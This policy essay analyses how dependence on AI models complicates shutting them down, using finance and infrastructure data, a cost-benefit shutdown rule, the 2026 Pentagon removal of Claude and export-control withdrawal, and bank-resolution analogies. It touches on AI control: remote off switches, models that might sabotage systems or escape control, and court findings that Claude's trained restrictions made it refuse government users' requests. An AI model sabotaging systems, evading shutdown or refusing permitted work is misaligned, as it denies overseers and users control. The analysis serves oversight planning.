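
Adoption figures are a poor measure of dependence, because a survey can count a tool as "in use" whether losing it would cause an inconvenience or a blackout. The best data come from finance, and most of them suggest that AI is commonly used there but not essential.

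In the Bank of England's survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within the next year, and JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater still did not let AI make trading decisions on its own. Cambridge Judge Business School found that four of the five most common uses of AI in the industry were back-office functions. The most common use was process automation, with 79% of respondents at the pilot stage or beyond. A bank that lost these tools would work more slowly and spend more on staff, but its customers could still make payments.

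In the 2024 survey, British financial firms rated 16% of their AI applications as high-impact, 22% as medium-impact and 62% as low-impact, the news site Tech Monitor reported. High-impact uses were most common in general insurance, retail banking, and risk and compliance. Fraud detection shows how a back-office tool can become essential. If a bank's screening model stopped, the bank would have to let payments through unchecked or hold them for staff to review, and no team at a large bank could review them all.

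A sudden loss of AI could do the most immediate damage in the energy sector. Pendleton and colleagues contrast a bank's AI model, whose failure might cause an unneeded fraud alert, with an AI-enabled control system at an electric or water utility, whose failure could cut off power or water. Uses within a utility also differ in urgency. ARI lists predictive maintenance, detection of unusual events, grid planning and permitting among the sector's uses of AI, and most of these could stop for a week without anyone losing power. HSToday adds load balancing, which matches electricity supply to demand and cannot wait, so a utility that relied on AI for it would need operators or conventional software ready to take over at once.

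Pendleton and colleagues describe the dependence between AI and infrastructure as running both ways, because AI needs data centres, which need electricity, water and telecommunications. A grid operator that relied on a hosted model to restore power after a blackout could find that the blackout had also shut down the model.

Health uses of AI are harder to sort into common and essential. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to look for abnormalities in medical images, and hospitals use similar tools. Withdrawing the Polish centres' software would not have stopped colonoscopies, but doctors might have missed more adenomas. This harm is serious, but officials weighing a shutdown could easily overlook it because it is almost invisible: no patient can tell that a working tool would have caught the growth.

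A 2024 Ernst & Young survey cited by ARI found that 64% of US federal employees and 51% of state and local employees used AI applications daily or several times a week. The Food and Drug Administration uses AI in reviewing drug applications, the Department of Transportation uses it to predict flight delays, and border officials use it to study crossing patterns. Losing these tools would probably slow reviews and make forecasts less accurate. A shutdown would be more likely to seriously impair military functions, including those for which the Pentagon relies on Claude.

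These judgements are based on what the tools do, because regulators rarely measure what would happen without them. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many respondents asked firms about third-party AI, but only a few asked how material or critical each application was. The Board concluded that financial firms had so far made "apparently limited use" of generative AI in critical functions, but were exploring new uses that could create critical dependencies. A government could therefore know that nearly every bank used a model but not know which payments would fail if it ordered the model off.

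### Weighing the danger against the disruption

An official who does have that information still needs a way to use it. One simple rule is to stop the system when

p × H > d × T

p is the probability that the system will cause a serious harm if it keeps running, and H is that harm in money. The daily loss from disruption is d, and T is the number of days until a fallback works. The left side is the expected harm of continuing, and the right side is the cost of stopping.

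Suppose, using invented numbers, that a widely used model has a 2% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, which is an expected harm of $1 billion, and that its users would lose $40 million each day without it. Their losses would reach $1 billion after 25 days, so that is the longest outage that shutting the model down could justify.

| Days until a fallback works | Cost of disruption | Stop, given a 2% chance of harm? | Chance of harm needed to break even |
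|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $400 million | Yes | 0.8% |
| 25 | $1 billion | Break-even | 2% |
| 60 | $2.4 billion | No | 4.8% |

The model is equally dangerous in every row, but with a 60-day gap a government would have to think the harm six times as likely as with a 10-day gap before shutting it down made sense. Dependence can therefore prevent the shutdown of a dangerous system even when everyone involved acts reasonably and nobody has a legal duty to keep it running.

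A partial fallback can make stopping worthwhile even if it works much less well than the AI system. Suppose the complete replacement takes 60 days, but after 10 days a manual procedure cuts the loss from $40 million a day to $10 million. The disruption then costs $400 million for the first 10 days and $500 million for the other 50. The total is $900 million, which makes stopping worthwhile again.

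The rule also compares stopping today only with never stopping, but a government could announce a withdrawal in advance. If the $1 billion of expected harm were spread evenly over a year, running the model for another 60 days while users prepared would add about $164 million of expected harm. That is much less than the $2.4 billion cost of stopping at once or the $1 billion of expected harm from carrying on. But giving notice is a poor choice when the danger is immediate, such as when someone is already using the model in an attack. It also fails if users don't prepare because they expect the government to postpone the date.

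In practice, p would be the most disputed number. If experts put it between 0.5% and 5%, the longest justifiable gap would range from about 6 days to just over 62. The daily loss is much easier to estimate, because companies know their revenue and hospitals know how many patients they see. An official who trusts only the estimate of daily loss will tend to leave the system on. Uncertainty about p does not justify treating it as zero, but the rule provides no way to choose between estimates.

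Adding up the losses in money also hides who bears each one. A shutdown reduces the developer's sales and makes the hospital's patients wait longer, while the harm from continuing may fall on people who have never used the model, perhaps in another country. A developer that applied the rule to its own accounts would count all of its lost revenue and leave out most of H. A hospital would count mainly its own disruption. Each could sensibly decide to continue even when stopping would be better for the public as a whole.

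A further difficulty is that people may die whether or not the system is shut down. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shutdown would delay treatment and cause 5 deaths, while continuing carries a 2% chance of 1,000 deaths. The expected toll of continuing is 20 deaths, so a plain count favours stopping. But the 5 deaths are close to certain, and families could trace them to the official's order. Anyone who thinks it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one may reject the plain count. The arithmetic also stops being useful if H stands for human extinction and someone assigns it an unlimited value, because even a minute p would then justify stopping almost anything.

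### Can a rival model fill the gap?

Competition is the best reason to expect T to be short. Several companies sell capable models over the internet, and a product designed to work with more than one of them can switch quickly. The Financial Stability Board also noted cheaper, high-performing open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that others can run them. An operator with its own copy and enough computing power could keep running such a model even if the original developer went offline or out of business.

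On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages, which gave users an unplanned test of their dependence on these systems. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, observed that it is unusual for all three to fail at once. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, Anthropic opened its investigation at 13:26 UTC and closed the incident at 16:23. The fault affected seven Claude models, including some older ones, so customers could not avoid it by choosing another version. Cornelißen pointed out that people working with coding agents had no obvious substitute because all three services were down together.

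All three services had problems at the same time for roughly an hour, less than the headlines implied. The Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) gives times for each service, converted here to UTC. Users began reporting trouble with Grok at 13:45, and it lasted about two hours. ChatGPT had problems from 14:43 to 16:55. Monitor includes Google's Gemini among the failed services, but Walker found only user reports and no confirmation from Google.

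Monitor also remarked that, surprisingly, the world had not stopped. That is mildly reassuring about how much essential work depended on these services in September 2026. It is weak evidence about the effects of a withdrawal lasting weeks, because most offices can put off a task until the afternoon and the hospital could hold its less urgent referrals until the next day.

Nobody outside the companies knows why the outages coincided. Anthropic said it had identified the cause but did not publish it. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* left open whether the failures were a coincidence or had a hidden shared dependency. Claude failed first, so its users may also have overloaded the rival services by switching to them, though no provider has confirmed this. If they did, a deliberate shutdown could also overload the remaining models, because customers would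 move to them and stay.

A flaw that several models share would be worse than an outage, because the rival models would stay online but be no safer to use. ARI notes that the training data of the main models overlap substantially. It cites a warning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many important decisions depend on the same model or algorithm, so failures are more likely to occur together. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned in November that common AI technologies and providers were deepening connections across the financial system.

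How much competition helps therefore depends on what has gone wrong. Customers can reasonably move to another developer if theirs goes bankrupt or an intruder tampers with its model, but moving may achieve nothing if the fault comes from training data or methods that the whole industry uses. No public evidence shows how often dangerous flaws would be shared across the industry. The September outage is not enough to determine this, because a service can go down for reasons unrelated to how its model behaves.

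In the first days of an emergency, an operator may not know which kind of flaw it faces. It would have to test the replacement for the same flaw and then check that the replacement could do the job. For the hospital, the second check would mean running the replacement on old referrals and comparing the results with the doctors' decisions. The time spent on these checks counts toward T. In the invented example, 28 days of checks would be enough to make stopping the model cost more than leaving it on, even if a rival had been available from the first hour.

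## What happened when AI models were ordered out of service in 2026?

The US government ordered Claude models out of use twice in 2026. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon took about seven months to finish. On 12 June, the Commerce Department restricted access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide the same day. No critical infrastructure designation hindered either removal. The first took longer mostly because so much military work already ran on Claude.

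### The dispute over use limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract, and Claude became the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks, Air Force Times reported. The military's version had looser terms than the commercial one. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

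Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. She also found that the company could not directly see how the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used the model.

In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

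On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to ban Claude if the company refused, by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers through which someone might sabotage or spy on government systems. Alternatively, he said he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits.

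Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump posted an order for every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

Both men also insisted that Anthropic keep serving the military in the meantime. Hegseth wrote that the company would continue to provide its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful. Neither post cited a law requiring this. In effect, the government had improvised a temporary duty to keep supplying a product it was calling a security risk. Nobody tested whether this duty could be enforced, because Amodei had already offered to help with the transition.

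### Who could have switched Claude off

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The main justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who warned that Anthropic might "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

The evidence in court did not support the idea that Anthropic could switch off a deployed model remotely. Once Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or read the prompts that users send. The deployed copy does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new version, which completely replaces the old one. By the time of the ruling, government lawyers had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic had real-time access and were arguing that it might slip something harmful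 into a future version.

This arrangement is the reverse of the hosted service that most customers use. If Claude had started to behave dangerously on a classified network, Anthropic might not have known, and could only have asked the Pentagon to stop the model. An order to Anthropic would have had no effect unless the Pentagon acted.

### Seven months of phase-out

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its branches 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. Contractors had to report how much they relied on Claude and start winding down their use of it.

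Replacing a model on a classified network requires testing the new model and may require recertifying the system built around it. As Lin describes the process for Claude, cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model for security and then evaluate it independently, giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its answers with earlier results and with human responses. One contractor told Air Force Times in March that recertification could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated 12 to 18 months where a new system replaced an existing one.

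Maven Smart System is a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting made by Palantir, a data-analysis company whose Maven-related contracts may be worth more than $1 billion. Two people familiar with Maven said that many of its prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) had been created with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said Palantir would have to switch to another model and rebuild parts of the software.

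Even so, Maven could survive the loss of Claude. The Pentagon designates some platforms "programmes of record", which gives them a dedicated place in its long-term budget. This status protects a platform such as Maven but would not oblige anyone to keep a particular model in it.

Many users did not want to give up Claude. An IT contractor said that career technology staff hated the order because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". A Pentagon technologist described colleagues who were "slow-rolling" the replacement while they kept building workflows with Claude. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. A chief information officer at another federal agency planned to delay, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline. Some who complied had to use much poorer substitutes. One official said staff were now doing some of Claude's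 data searches by hand in Microsoft Excel.

Reuters had reported that Claude supported US operations in the conflict with Iran, and its sources said in March that this also continued after the designation. Continued use alone doesn't show whether officials thought Claude was very risky. They may have sincerely believed it was risky but depended on it so much that losing it in the middle of a war seemed worse, or they may never have thought it very risky. Lin preferred the second explanation, partly because Michael emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

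In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago".

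On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report relaying the BBC's account, the Pentagon had meant to finish by the end of August but ran about two months late because Claude was in several systems. The report mentions Maven as one place where the military had installed it. Michael's account and the BBC's are compatible only if systems other than Maven caused the delay. The dates suggest an overrun of about five weeks, not two months.

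Most of the seven months was planned. Trump allowed six months in his first post, before any user had resisted, so even officials who were furious with Anthropic accepted that the military could not drop Claude overnight. The overrun is harder to explain. Technical work probably accounts for some of it, but staff also expected a settlement, and from late March a court order blocked one of the two legal bases for the designation.

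"Stopped using" also had a narrower meaning than Hegseth's first post implied. Government lawyers told Lin's court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's summary. The lawyers also said that the designation before that court did not prevent a contractor from using a general Claude licence to write software for a military system. In April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model, according to news reports that Lin cited.

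### The civilian agencies stopped within days

Trump's order also reached agencies that used Claude for more ordinary work, and most of them acted much faster. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI platform on 27 February. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. Lin found that eight agencies besides the Pentagon had ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products, most of them within hours.

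This comparison is better than most because the agencies were responding to the same order about the same company's models. The agencies' lawyers described the removals as "internal IT housekeeping", a choice among optional tools. That description would have fit poorly if the model being changed were inside a targeting platform. The military had built much more on top of Claude than the agencies had, but no designation separated the two groups.

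The comparison has weaknesses. Trump gave the Pentagon six months and civilian agencies none, so the gap partly reflects his deadlines. The civilian removals were also tested only briefly, because Lin suspended the order on 26 March. Nor does a fast removal prove that an agency was ready. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was disabling Claude and then, on 2 March, told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". A hospital that disabled a model before checking its dependencies might not discover what it relied on until the service failed.

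Some private firms also found substitutes quickly. One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The change disrupted other firms. Trade associations told the court that members had terminated contracts and that some did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude.

### Two courts and two laws

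Anthropic went to court in California and in Washington because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, each with its own route for appeal. The judges reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252, on sensitive military systems | 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal technology purchases |
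| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Was the designation retaliation for speech? | Yes, officials were punishing public criticism | No, Anthropic had refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes, soon after the exclusion |
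| Result | Set the designation aside | Left the exclusion in force |

Lin thought the official reasons were a pretext. Michael's memo appeared one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation, and it relied heavily on Anthropic's "hostile" conduct in the press. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its own supplier, and her March order had expressly allowed it to switch from Claude to another one. She struck down the punishment attached to the removal, including the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

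The government asked Lin to leave the designation in place while it corrected any legal errors. Judges deciding such requests consider how disruptive cancelling the government's action would be. Lin mentioned an earlier environmental case in which an appeals court left a decision in place because cancelling it would have been economically disastrous and might have caused regional blackouts. She saw no comparable danger here. But the same reasoning could affect a future shutdown. A court that found an agency had approved an AI system unlawfully might still let the approval stand because too many people relied on the system, even if it had no critical infrastructure label and no one had a legal duty to keep it running.

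The Washington court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start, and in April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary in the Clearinghouse litigation database, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having courts manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

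Five months later, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had ample support for its decision. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation.

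Lin had found similar evidence less persuasive. She found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had run into refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked quickly to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the military operation.

The majority accepted the broad removal partly because a narrower one would have been slow. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas approved of choosing a "clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. In an emergency, an official who does not know where a model is running may also find it easier to ban it everywhere than to restrict its dangerous uses.

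Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas also took seriously the prospect of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. He read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to "deny" its function, even with good intentions. The Pentagon could therefore argue that a remote off switch in a military model is a supply-chain risk, even if the developer kept it in case the model became dangerous. The court did not rule on such a case, because Anthropic had no switch, but a cautious supplier might choose not to build one.

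Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, which would exclude a supplier that openly enforced its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being called a security threat. Seventeen former US officials from both parties later urged the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

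On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A win for Anthropic would lift the ban on buying from the company, but would not require the Pentagon to reinstall Claude.

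### The June export-control letter

The Commerce Department used a different power on 12 June. Export rules let it send a single company a letter requiring a licence before that company shares a particular product or technology with particular people or countries. The department does not need to publish a rule or invite comments first, and the requirement can apply as soon as the letter arrives. In August 2022 it used such a letter to stop Nvidia selling its most advanced AI chips to China without a licence.

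The June letter concerned access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Under US export control law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, although permanent residents are exempt. A company therefore may not be able to comply just by blocking foreign internet addresses, and needs to know its users' nationalities.

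An online AI service rarely knows its users' citizenship. It may have an email address, a payment card and an approximate location, but none of these establishes citizenship. Business customers are harder to check, because one company account can serve thousands of employees, and a product built on the model can pass along requests from people the developer has never dealt with. Anthropic could not have checked all of them in an afternoon, and violating export law can lead to criminal penalties. Shutting the models off for everyone was the quick way to be sure of complying.

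The restriction on some users thus led to a suspension for all users, including Americans whom the letter did not target. The suspension lasted until the department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

Customers lost access to Anthropic's two newest models but kept the older Claude models, and the order did not affect rival companies' services. A business that had moved a product to Fable 5 on launch day had at most three days of work to undo and could probably return to the model it had used the week before. Anyone who needed abilities that only the new models had would have had no equal substitute at Anthropic. But few organisations can have reorganised their staff or closed down an older procedure to rely on the new models in three days.

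The letter worked as an emergency brake, although Congress had not written the export rules to stop dangerous AI systems. It was also hard to challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the ordinary law on reviewing agency action. Lin's ruling against the Pentagon was based partly on that law. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, but that would take far longer than an afternoon.

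The same kind of order may not work as well next time. Americans lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not separate them from other users. A developer that had verified its users' nationality could obey an identical letter and keep serving most of its domestic customers. If a model were dangerous to the United States itself, officials would need a power that also covered domestic use.

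### How the two removals differed

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in service | About two years | Three days |
| Available substitutes | Rival models, after testing and certification for classified networks | Older Claude models and rival services, at once |
| Who held the switch | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic |
| Time to full stop | About seven months | Hours |
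| Who objected or resisted | Users and IT staff delayed; Anthropic challenged the designation but offered to help with the move | Anthropic complied the same day |

The two cases differ in almost every respect listed in the table, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference mattered. The June withdrawal was fast largely because Anthropic ran the models itself, while at the Pentagon many separate teams each had to remove their own copy or connection. If the military had used Claude only through Anthropic's servers, one decision could have disabled it within hours, but the work that depended on it would have stopped before any replacement was ready.

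Neither case was a response to an AI system that had escaped control. The Pentagon was arguing over contract terms and hypothetical future behaviour, and it could wait six months. Officials facing a model that was helping an attacker or sabotaging the systems it ran on would not have that long. Under that pressure, the Pentagon might well have removed Claude much faster, with more disruption to its operations, but how much faster can't be reliably estimated from its experience.

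The June withdrawal is weak evidence of what would happen if a developer had to withdraw a model that people had relied on for years. Anthropic's customers could go back to the procedures they had used the week before, but a hospital that had long sorted its referrals with a hosted model would have no such recent procedure. A broader order could also have covered the older Claude models, removing the easiest fallback.

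AI had no critical infrastructure designation, so neither case directly tested what one would do. But the Pentagon's experience shows that an AI system's removal can be delayed for a long time without one. Claude had informally become a national-security asset. The military relied on it in war, and Hegseth had praised its "exquisite capabilities" three days before he banned it. That reliance kept Claude in service for another seven months but did not prevent its removal, because the officials in charge were determined to remove it and had other suppliers.

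Trump and Hegseth's determination to remove Claude may be the least typical feature of the case. They had publicly staked their authority on the removal and would have been embarrassed if Claude had stayed. Officials considering the shutdown of a dangerous system would more often be under pressure to keep it, from users like those who were slow to stop using Claude in March and from a developer less willing than Anthropic to help its customer leave.

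Michael told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and that the Pentagon now wanted several. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. He had an obvious interest in saying so. In March, a contractor had complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Once several models have passed certification, the Pentagon should be able to remove any one of them in much less than seven months, as long as its teams do not build their workflows around one model again.

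## What does too-big-to-fail banking show about closing what others depend on?

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments spent more than a decade preparing to handle failing banks without bailouts or a wider crisis. The first large test came in March 2023. Swiss officials had a finished plan for Credit Suisse but arranged a merger with public support instead. American officials closed Silicon Valley Bank and then protected every depositor, even though nobody had designated it as systemically important. In both cases, fear of disruption mattered more than the bank's designation or its plan, although the plan gave the Swiss a second option.

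### Why governments rescue some banks

Depositors can withdraw their money at any time, but a bank lends most of it out for years. This means the bank can't repay everyone at once, even if its loans are sound. Once depositors doubt a bank, each has a reason to withdraw before the others do, and the resulting run can make the bank fail.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology firms and their investors, held about $192 billion in deposits at the end of 2022. On 8 March 2023, it announced a loss of about $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were about to withdraw another $100 billion the morning after, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), an official international review.

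Governments let most companies fail, but a bank's failure can spread. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, called a firm too big to fail if its size, complexity, connections and critical functions meant that its sudden liquidation would severely damage the economy. Zhang quotes this definition in *Are AI Companies Too Big to Fail?* and applies a version of it to AI companies.

A very large bank is hard to close because rivals can't quickly take over its business. Connections matter because a bank's debts are other institutions' assets, so its losses become theirs. If a bank handles a large share of payments, its customers have few substitutes. Panic can also spread between banks that have no dealings with each other. After SVB failed, depositors moved money out of other banks, and officials worried most about those that resembled SVB in their business or funding.

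### How an expected rescue changes behaviour

The prospect of a rescue can encourage risky behaviour years before any rescue happens. Lenders normally charge a bank interest for the risk that it won't repay them, but they charge less if they expect the government to step in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally risky banks each borrow $200 billion, and lenders charge the first 5% but the second only 4.7% because they expect the government to rescue it. The second bank saves $600 million a year, although the government has paid nothing. The bank can use the savings to undercut its rival and grow, which makes a rescue more likely.

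The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2014 that this implicit subsidy had been worth up to $70 billion to the largest banks in the United States in 2012, and up to $300 billion to those in the euro area. These are the upper ends of the estimated ranges, which are wide because nobody can observe what the banks would have paid to borrow if no one had expected a rescue.

Expecting a rescue can make banks careless, a problem economists call moral hazard. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2019), part of the international standards for bank regulation, warns that this expectation can increase risk-taking, weaken the discipline lenders impose and make future distress more likely.

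### Scoring a bank, and an AI provider

Regulators score the world's largest banks every year to decide which are systemically important. The November 2025 list had 29 banks, according to Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment*. The method compares each bank with a large sample of banks on several indicators:

indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ total for the sample) × 10,000

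A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures (roughly, everything it could lose money on) scores 300 for size. Regulators average the indicators within each of five categories and then average the five results, so each category counts for 20%. Banks that score 130 or more must have extra shareholders' capital. The BIS, which hosts the committee, lists surcharges from 1% to 3.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets.

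No AI regulator uses such a score, but each category has a plausible counterpart.

| Category (20% each) | What it measures for a bank | Counterpart for an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | Share of all AI use that runs on its models |
| Interconnectedness | Debts to and from other financial institutions; securities issued | Products built on its models, and the suppliers and investors that rely on its contracts |
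| Substitutability | Payments handled, assets held for others, securities underwritten | Essential services that use its models and have no tested fallback |
| Complexity | Derivatives, trading assets and assets that are hard to value | Private copies, customised versions and links to other software that someone would have to trace |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts abroad | Users and data centres outside the home government's reach |

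In late 2025, Zhang judged that AI companies were already huge and closely connected, but that AI was still "nice to have" for most users. Her evidence of connection was financial, such as OpenAI's $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle. Such evidence shows who would lose money if OpenAI failed, but is of little use for identifying which hospital would lose its referral system if OpenAI withdrew a model. An AI score would need to measure financial exposure and reliance on a model separately.

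The committee caps the substitutability score at 500 because the category affected banks that dominate payments and similar services more than it intended. In its worked example, a hypothetical bank holds a fifth of the assets that banks look after for clients. The cap cuts the bank's substitutability score from 837 to 500 and its overall score from 350 to 283, which reduces its capital surcharge from 2% to 1.5%. A score meant to predict how hard an AI system would be to stop shouldn't have this cap, because the lack of a substitute is the main difficulty.

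Like the American definition of critical infrastructure, the score measures the damage a failure would cause and ignores how likely the failure is. But a bank that becomes more important has to hold more capital, which gives it a reason to become less important. Critical infrastructure designation mostly brings an American company help, so an AI developer would have a reason to seek it.

### The remedies built after 2008

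Regulators use the term "resolution" for managing a bank's failure so that its vital functions continue and its investors, not taxpayers, bear the losses. A resolution plan, or living will, sets out in advance how this would work.

To give the plan money to absorb losses, large banks must issue bonds that the authorities can cancel or convert into shares, a step called a bail-in. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets and owes $95 billion, of which $10 billion is in such bonds. If it loses $8 billion, it owes $3 billion more than it owns. The authorities cancel the existing shares and convert the bonds into new ones. The bank now has $92 billion in assets and owes $85 billion. Its former bondholders own it, and its depositors have lost nothing.

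Officials also need legal powers they can use over a weekend. Under the international standard, they should be able to take control of a bank, replace its managers, move its deposits and loans to a temporary "bridge bank", and briefly stop its trading partners from cancelling contracts. They should not need the consent of shareholders or creditors.

### Credit Suisse had a plan

Credit Suisse was on the global list of systemically important banks and had prepared thoroughly. FINMA, the Swiss regulator, began intensive meetings with foreign authorities in summer 2022. It valued the bank twice for a possible bail-in, worked through legal problems abroad and eventually needed only five days to put the plan into effect.

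Near-final documents went to the foreign authorities on Saturday 18 March 2023. Under the plan, FINMA would have wiped out the shareholders, converted more than 50 billion Swiss francs of bonds and other instruments into capital, and appointed new managers. The bank would have reopened on Monday with capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, several times the usual requirement.

On Sunday, however, Credit Suisse agreed to a takeover by its larger rival, UBS. The government used an emergency decree to let the deal proceed without a vote by either bank's shareholders. It also agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses after UBS had borne the first 5 billion. The Swiss National Bank offered up to 200 billion francs in loans, half of them backed by the government. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs, while holders of one class of its bonds lost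 about 16 billion.

Swiss officials feared that a bail-in would frighten markets already nervous about the American bank failures. They also doubted that more capital alone would restore customers' trust in Credit Suisse. The Financial Stability Board concluded that the plan could have worked. The Board had an interest in this conclusion because it wrote the international standard it was reviewing, but the foreign authorities involved had also said they were ready to support the plan. Most of the people a Swiss expert group interviewed thought the risk of a wider crisis was considerably less serious than the National Bank and the finance ministry did.

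The merger cost the public less than it might have. Credit Suisse repaid the government-backed loans by the end of May, and UBS gave up the guarantee in August. The plan would also have needed a public credit line, of 100 billion francs. But Global Relay's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management* reports the view of Agustín Carstens, then head of the BIS, that the plan would have imposed losses on more investors and so required less public support.

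The preparation was useful because FINMA would have carried out the plan that Sunday if the merger talks had failed. But officials don't have to use a workable plan, and they will probably prefer an alternative that looks less disruptive in the short term. That choice can make the next failure harder to handle. The Financial Stability Board warned that repeated takeovers could make large banks even larger. Similarly, if the customers of a withdrawn AI model all moved to the leading rival, that rival's model would become harder to withdraw.

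### SVB had no label

Silicon Valley Bank was not on the global list of systemically important banks. It filed its first American resolution plan in December 2022, and officials were still reviewing it when the bank failed in March 2023. Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, had not filed one.

California's regulator closed SVB on Friday 10 March and put the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in charge. The FDIC at first took the course that would cost its insurance fund least, which was to protect deposits up to the insurance limit and offer depositors with more than that a partial payment within a week and a certificate for the rest. By Sunday, officials feared that businesses would pull their money out of similar banks, so the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury invoked an exception for systemic risk and protected all deposits at SVB and Signature.

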